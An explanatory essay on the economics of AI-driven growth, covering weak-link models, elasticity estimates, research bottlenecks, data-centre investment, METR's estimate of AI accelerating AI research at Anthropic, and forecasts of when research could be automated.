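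Davidson thought it about 75% likely that human population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income. If he is wrong, more AI researchers might raise growth much less than these models imply. AI workers could still speed up growth by doing production work, because machines can build more machines without a rising flow of ideas. The case for faster growth therefore depends less on economic history than the case for hyperbolic growth does.

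The argument is hard to test before automation goes much further. At 5% automation everywhere, the condition gives a total of only 0.38, so we would expect steady growth whether or not the model is right.

### A loop inside AI software

The feedback loop within AI software doesn't run through output and population, as the old loop did. Research makes AI more efficient, so the same chips can do more research, which makes AI more efficient again. In Davidson and colleagues' fastest case, which leads to a singularity within six years, software contributes 1.00 of the total of 1.33, hardware contributes 0.25, and the terms that work through output contribute 0.08. The result therefore comes mainly from new feedback within computing, and only slightly from restoring the old link between output and research.

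Tadepalli studies the software loop alone, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Efficiency plays the role that population growth played in the old loop. Raising capability alone only spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and human researchers still limit progress if only efficiency rises.

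Acceleration in this model requires both to improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for identifying the constraint. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

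The software loop could also run much faster than the old one, since children take years to become inventors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They calculate that, once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

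Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to AI research. If returns stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months, so a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. But software cannot speed up every step in the feedback loop, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

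Feedback through output is slower, because people have to sell the extra goods and services, invest the proceeds and build more chips and data centres. But if this feedback is strong enough, AI progress can keep accelerating even if software research contributes nothing, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Acceleration in software also might not spread to the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output. AI can learn to improve algorithms more easily because a computer can test each change quickly and cheaply. Feedback is slower or less reliable in many other jobs, and good training data for them may be scarce. AI could then keep getting better at improving AI while adding little to the growth of world output.

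## What could keep a restored feedback from accelerating growth?

AI could become extremely productive at some tasks and still add little to total output, because the economy also needs the tasks that AI does badly. Economists call such tasks weak links. They are hard to replace, so they limit output however cheap everything else becomes. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made a rubber seal brittle. The seal was an O-ring, and Kremer named an economic theory after it.

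### How weak links limit output

The size of the effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose the economy has two groups of tasks:

output = [a × (group 1)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + b × (group 2)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)]^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

The constants a and b are weights. When σ is one half, the equation becomes

1 ÷ output = a ÷ (group 1) + b ÷ (group 2)

Similarly, a traveller who covers the first stage of a two-stage journey instantly still needs the usual time for the second. If a and b are both one half and each group starts at 1, output also starts at 1, and increasing group 1 alone can never raise it above 2. This ceiling disappears when σ is 1 or more.

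Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain from unlimited output in one group of tasks. If that group now accounts for a share s of the economy, total output multiplies by

[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones applies this to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. If σ is one half, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer. The table also covers all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of labour income, or a third of output.

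| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) cites the 19% gain and stresses that it would arrive over decades. It was written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay.

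These gains leave out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, includes a similar calculation in which those people move to the remaining tasks. If AI did a third of the work, each remaining task would get one and a half times as many workers and machines, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that a former accountant is as productive as anyone else at nursing or building.

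The two papers also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the capital–labour elasticity, and suggest that only values below about a third would prevent massive gains. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, just below that threshold. They cite a survey of many studies that puts the capital–labour elasticity itself at about 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They also argue that any such estimate is an upper bound on σ, because firms can automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. This argument is sound, but it leaves a wide range of possible values for σ, and the gains in the table rise steeply as σ increases.

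### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus had already used the elasticity of substitution to check whether growth was about to take off. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* first circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. If computing can easily replace other inputs, then as it gets cheaper, people should spend a growing share of their income on it, capital's share of national income should rise, and productivity growth should speed up. If computing is a poor replacement, its share of spending should shrink as its price falls. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

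Later data are mostly consistent with his view. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business, the share of income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period. Jones notes that someone with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Growth in output per hour has picked up since 2019 but remains slower than in the postwar decades.

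Capital's share of income is the exception. It rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as one would expect if a singularity were approaching. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 2170. But the rise also fits Jones and Tonetti's model, in which machines take over more tasks while each task they already do gets cheaper. Some economists attribute part of it to growing market power. All of these figures describe ordinary computers, which need people to use them, so they are weak evidence about AI systems that could replace the user as well.

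### Automation and US growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use their model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. Firms in the model do each task with people or machines, whichever costs less. The two cost the same when a firm switches to machines, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machines keep improving faster than people do.

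To measure this, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

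Total factor productivity grew 1.2% a year over the period. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing kinds of machines had kept improving, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the same tasks.

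The estimate depends heavily on the history of automation generated by the language model. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as that history indicates, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and other sources could explain nearly all of the growth. The accounting is therefore good evidence that automation has mattered, but a weak basis for precise forecasts.

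### Simulated growth with AI

To run the same model forward, Jones and Tonetti add research to it. They assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy and is funded from output, so the model includes the feedback from output to research. They set diminishing returns to research (β) at 3, close to the estimates for the US economy described earlier, and assume the population grows 1% a year.

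In their slow scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the fast scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy outpace people by 9.5 percentage points a year, as they have in the computer industry. The results have changed between drafts.

| Scenario | Simulated growth, March 2026 draft | Simulated growth, May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
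| AI continues the past | 2.0%, rising to 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% | 2.0%, rising to 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0% |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 4.2%, rising to 6.1% and 9.6% | 4.7%, rising to 7.3% and 13.0% |

In the March draft, the slow scenario reaches 2.5% growth only in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the fast scenario at 13% in 2040. That is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but in the March draft, income in the fast scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The fast scenario also starts with growth at more than twice the actual rate, so it serves better as an illustration of a different economy than as a forecast for today's.

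Jones and Tonetti compress the strength of the feedback into one number, Φ, which plays the same role as the total in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1. It is about 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. When Φ is below 1 and automation approaches completion without ever reaching it, growth settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

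With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, this gives growth of 19% a year. Even the slow scenario eventually leads to very fast growth, though the transition takes far longer than a century. But the eventual growth rate falls to 9% if Φ is 0.90, and to zero if the population stops growing, as the United Nations expects this century.

The long-run outcome depends on whether people must keep doing some tasks forever. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth in the model eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so growth statistics during that time could not show which path the economy was on.

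### How fast AI takes over tasks

Critics of these simulations mostly object to the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's equations show why it matters so much. As long as capital's share of income is stable, and leaving aside other sources of productivity growth,

growth in output per worker = improvement in human work + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on those that remain, which strengthens the weak links. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's values of 0.3 for σ and 0.5% a year for improvement in human work.

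| Automation rate | Years to automate half the remaining tasks | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 | 2.9% |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 17 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 7 | 15% |
| 21% | 3 | 30% |

Explosive growth is therefore still possible with weak links, but only if AI keeps taking over half of the remaining human work about every three years. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. The exact elasticity matters less here. Lowering σ to 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor reports from a later draft, still leaves growth in the last row at 27%.

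Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what they learned on one task began to help with others. It also argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to reflect this change. It predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person, after which the weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour.

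Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades. Their examples include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race showed that they could work. Bayesian Investor's best evidence is rapid progress on tests of cognitive work. The argument is weakest when it extends that progress to wiring and nursing, because there it relies on a few promising results in robotics.

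*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes a different criticism, that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that grows with investment.

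The point about profits is only partly convincing, because companies had the same incentive to remove bottlenecks throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, and they still automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks a year. Digital workers would not change the model much by themselves, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply enough. The separate AI loop is the more serious omission, since it could raise the automation rate well above anything in the historical data.

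A rough calculation shows that the growth rate depends heavily on how long automation takes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if AI supplied unlimited labour for 90% of tasks and people moved to the other 10%, output would rise 100-fold with σ at 0.5 and about 27-fold with σ at 0.3. A 27-fold increase means growth of 39% a year if it takes ten years, but only about 7% if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible and that unlimited AI labour is a generous assumption. If AI only multiplied the effort going into each task by ten, output could rise at most tenfold, even if machines did everything.

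### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also has weak links. A drug project, for example, needs ideas, laboratory work and clinical trials, and AI may speed up only some of these. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.

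In the short run, making the machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of the budget. If machines account for a fifth of spending, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. Their share shrinks as they improve at the tasks they already do, so each further improvement matters less. The share grows when they learn new tasks.

Large improvements follow the same pattern as in the wider economy. With σ at 0.5, machines that did half of all research tasks infinitely well would make progress four times as fast as people working alone on the same budget. If they did 90%, progress would be 100 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the last tasks AI learns to do. Benjamin Jones adds that new ideas then face a second set of bottlenecks in producing ordinary goods and services.

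Tadepalli finds the same problem in the AI software feedback loop. If the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks make up more and more of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast it proceeds. In Tadepalli's simulations, though, efficiency was usually the tighter constraint.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even if AI can do every research task, a very large number of researchers may not speed up progress in proportion, because different teams can make the same discovery. The research equation allows for some of this duplication through the exponent λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

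In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how much research effort people can use productively at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, and they usually need several rounds.

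Better tools raise the limit on how much research can usefully be done in parallel. An accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more computing power. Trammell thinks such tools have generally improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger constraint. Automated research could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow far faster than the number of people ever did.

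Suppose, as a simplified case, that AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, which gives hyperbolic growth without a ceiling. Suppose also that software efficiency is doubling every year when the ceiling begins to limit growth.

| Rise in the ceiling when software efficiency doubles | Growth exponent (B) | Result |
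|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0.5 | infinite in about 3 years |
| 74% | 0.3 | infinite in about 5 years |
| 41% | 0 | steady exponential growth |
| 23% | −0.2 | growth slows down |

The first three rows correspond to the cases Trammell describes: the usual result still holds, an explosion happens more slowly, or growth becomes faster without accelerating indefinitely. Estimates of returns to software research, such as Tadepalli's, therefore still rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips if they are below 1, but estimates above 1 are no longer enough to show that one would happen.

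The ceiling has two main causes. First, some steps have to follow others. More chips can run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one. Second, researchers have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and exchange records instantly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

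Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same mistakes, which could slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But future AI teams could be more varied than human ones, and each system could become a better researcher, which would help even if the number of systems did not grow.

Trammell concludes that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that nobody can forecast its timing without knowing how fast the ceiling rises. Hardly anyone has tried to measure that rate. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see how large a group can get before additional agents stop helping.

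### Whether computing power would hold back AI research

AI systems doing research would need computing power both to run and to test their ideas by training new models. If experiments are a bottleneck, millions of these systems would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose researchers and computing power each account for half the cost of AI research, and AI makes the supply of researchers unlimited while the stock of chips stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that research becomes only 1.35 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3, twice as fast if it is 0.5, and eight times as fast if it is 0.75. If the elasticity is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit.

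Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Researchers could easily replace computing power in the version that counted total computing power, but research required both in the version that allowed for the growing size of the leading models.

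The second version is more realistic if researchers must test ideas on models close to full size, because each test then needs more computing power as models grow, while the first is more realistic if small models reveal which ideas will work on large ones. People who expect rapid progress add that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The data cover only four companies, which is too few to settle the question yet.

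Computing power could also limit how many AI workers the rest of the economy can use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that an AI system as efficient as the human brain would need about $15,000 of computing per worker. At that price, a standard growth model without technological progress gives growth above 30% a year if people invest at least a fifth of output, which is normal. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, people would have to invest all their output. But hardware prices were falling fast enough to drop tenfold in about eight years.

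### Regulation, scarce resources and work reserved for people

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and find none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, compared with Davidson's 30%. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they still expected explosive growth eventually, but they thought AI that could replace most workers was decades away and doubted that software progress alone would bring it about.

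They take regulation more seriously than most of the other objections, but still judge it "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or limit the data that companies may use. Large data centres are easy to find, and a visible disaster could create public support for strict rules. But to hold growth down for decades, governments worldwide would have to cooperate even as the economic and military rewards for abandoning the restrictions rose and the cost of training AI fell.

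Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s, it banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, but people smuggled out both, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was trying to stop other countries from catching up, not to slow its own growth. Rules that keep people in particular jobs could work better, since a single country can enforce them and each protected job becomes a weak link.

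Land, energy and raw materials are harder to evaluate. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. In their equations, growth is hyperbolic as long as inputs that output cannot buy have a weight of less than about a third in production. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, so they would start well below that threshold. If σ is below 1, however, their share would rise as everything else became abundant, and they could limit growth much sooner than today's share suggests.

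People might also prefer some goods and services to come from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underestimates what AI could do if it could flexibly replace human workers. Jones gives the objection more weight and mentions art, music and sport as work that people may choose to keep. If people always did 5% of tasks and machines did the rest without limit, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output with σ at 0.3, before counting gains from workers moving into the remaining jobs. Growth could be very fast during that rise, but afterwards it would depend on how quickly people improved at the work they had kept.

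## Is output already feeding back into research effort through AI?

Evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that output is only partly feeding back into research effort through AI. Companies are spending very large sums on computing power, and AI has probably sped up AI research for at least one leading developer. But economists have not yet found a clear rise in productivity across the economy, so AI has produced little of the extra output needed to pay for the next round of chips.

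### From output to computing power

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. That already exceeds spending during the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year.

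Computing capacity is growing quickly too. The table combines estimates from three Epoch AI publications. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cover quarterly sales. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* covers the total since 2022, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* covers the most recent year.

| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
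|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips | latest year | 2.6 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents | latest year | 4.6 times |

The growth rate of computing power has fallen as the stock of chips has grown, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would have risen. The last row is higher because newer chips run AI agents much more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. Bogaart and colleagues see some signs of a further slowdown in sales since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations.

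Who pays for the chips matters as much as how many chips are bought. If AI raises output and its users use the gain to buy more computing power, the feedback loop can sustain itself. Lenders and investors can pay for chips in advance, but they will stop if output doesn't rise as a result.

Until recently, the five largest US cloud companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their own operations. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed their capital spending on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder reported that spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, and that Alphabet had just raised $85 billion by selling shares. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Much of this cash comes from advertising,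 shopping and ordinary cloud services, so a company could fund its data centres without borrowing even if AI didn't pay for itself.

The AI developers' own accounts are a better guide. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so customers covered about 97% of the company's operating costs. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. The companies count revenue differently, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

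Anthropic's customers can cover its costs partly because it rents computing power from companies that paid for the buildings and chips up front. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing rapidly or investors make up the difference.

AI developers' revenue growth accelerated for a while. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November, according to Fortune. Growth of 47% a quarter would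 still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, slightly faster than the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's spending on computing.

### From computing power to AI research

The best measurement of AI's effect on research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

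METR based its published estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
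| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear right answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the results may not carry over to messier work.

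METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival companies move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence is open to several interpretations.

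Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at published models could see a single jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models rule out that reading. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's assessment, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record and also above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

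Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research effort. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If the computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
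2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments follows its old path, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra puts the present requirement at roughly ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which agrees well with this, but people often judge their own productivity poorly. Cotra's second step also depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5 and each made up half of research costs, the formula in the previous section implies that even unlimited researchers could at most double the pace. A two- to threefold improvement in methods would therefore point to an elasticity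 of at least 0.5. This evidence is weak, because AI may also have saved computing power by choosing better experiments.

Counts of code or spending can make AI's effect on research look even larger. According to Epoch AI, the amount OpenAI researchers spend on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year of that growth would multiply spending by about 4,000, but nobody would expect research to speed up that much. The reason, according to a discussion of work by Kwa, a METR researcher, is that easier coding lets people test more ideas but may not help them find good ones more often.

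METR's assessment is good evidence that AI now contributes substantially to AI research. It does not establish hyperbolic growth, which would require the pace of research to keep rising. The evidence is equally consistent with a one-time gain, such as research settling at twice its old speed.

### Research outside AI

Mathematics has changed faster than any other field with a usable record. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

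These results count against the idea that AI can only speed up research on itself. But mathematicians need no laboratories or clinical trials, and a computer can check a proof, so weak links hold back mathematics less than they do most fields. A famous theorem may also add nothing to economic output for decades. In 17% of new biology papers, researchers acknowledge using language models, which shows that many biologists use them but not that they discover more.

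### From research to output

Broad productivity figures show little effect from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found only small effects on aggregate productivity growth and concluded that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers finished most of their analysis in June, before much of the research described above. In November, Furman saw some signs of higher productivity from AI but called them "debatable and not large".

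The world economy grew about 3.3% in 2024, no faster than its average since 2000. AI may be too small to affect that figure noticeably. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenues, annualized, are about $108 billion, equal to 0.3% of US GDP, and some of that comes from customers abroad.

The investment boom is far larger, but it is a different kind of evidence because statisticians count building a data centre as output, whether or not anyone ever does useful work with it. Productivity rises only if the economy produces more from the same workers and machines. A boom can even raise output while lowering productivity, if companies put labour and materials into buildings that turn out to have little use.

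Furman estimated the boom's effect with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of this extra investment went on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. In the simulation, the buildout raised US GDP by about 0.3% over roughly two years. The total rose to 0.6% after including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend.

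Imports matter less for world output, because another country produced them. The US makes up about a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates, so the extra investment equals roughly 0.3% of world output, again spread over about two years. This is small compared with world growth of more than 3% a year.

Some of the boom also displaced other investment. US private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The economy was already close to full employment, and extra demand then tends to raise interest rates and squeeze sectors such as housing. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

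The simulation measures how the spending affected demand. Furman deliberately left productivity out of it, so it cannot show that AI has failed to raise productivity. Defenders and critics of the AI forecasts should both be able to accept the result.

### Telling a closed loop from a one-time boom

While money is plentiful, a feedback loop in which output funds more research through AI looks like an investment boom. The two should diverge later, and some measurements would show the difference much sooner than others.

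| Measurement | If the loop is closing | If this is a one-time boom | When it should become clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Keeps rising although staff and computing power grow no faster | Stays near twice the old pace or falls back | late 2027 |
| Money for data centres | AI revenue pays for a growing share | Spending drops when lenders and investors withdraw | 2027–2028 |
| AI revenue | Reaches several per cent of US GDP | Levels off well below that | end of 2028 |
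| Productivity outside the computer industry | Growth rises and goes on rising | Growth stays level, or rises once and fades | five to ten years, unless the rise is very large |

If the cloud companies' spending equalled their cash flow in late 2026 and both kept growing at the rates Epoch AI found, outside investors would have to fund 28% of the spending a year later and 48% after two years. Investors are unlikely to keep raising their share that quickly for long, so probably either AI income will grow faster or spending will grow more slowly.

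Anthropic and OpenAI together earned more than five times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. If their revenue grew fourfold each year, it would equal 1.3% of US GDP in late 2027 and 5% in late 2028. Customers probably wouldn't keep paying that much unless AI helped them produce more or replaced other costs. Limited supply could hold revenue down even if demand is strong. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

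Productivity would take longest to show a change because the yearly figures are noisy. If they typically vary by one percentage point around a trend of 2%, a rise in the trend to 3% would take about five years to stand out, while a rise to 5% would show within a year or two. Even several years of fast growth would not prove that output was feeding back into research through AI. US output per hour grew nearly 3% a year for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and then slowed again. To prove feedback, growth would have to keep rising after data-centre spending had levelled off.

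### The AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil

Two forecasts from November 2026 give very different dates for the automation that would complete the feedback loop from output to research effort. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. The group's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

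The AI Futures Project's main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Its forecast therefore depends heavily on the link from computing power to research, and very little on whether AI has raised output. Erdil argued in 2025 that software progress alone was unlikely to bring explosive growth, and he gave much more weight to the slower steps through chips, factories and the rest of the economy.

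Whether such AI arrives by the end of 2027 will be a moderate test of the two views. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then and Erdil gives it 20%, which overstates Erdil's estimate because that figure covers an extra year. Someone who began with equal confidence in both views would have 38% confidence in the AI Futures Project's view if the AI had not arrived, and 71% if it had.

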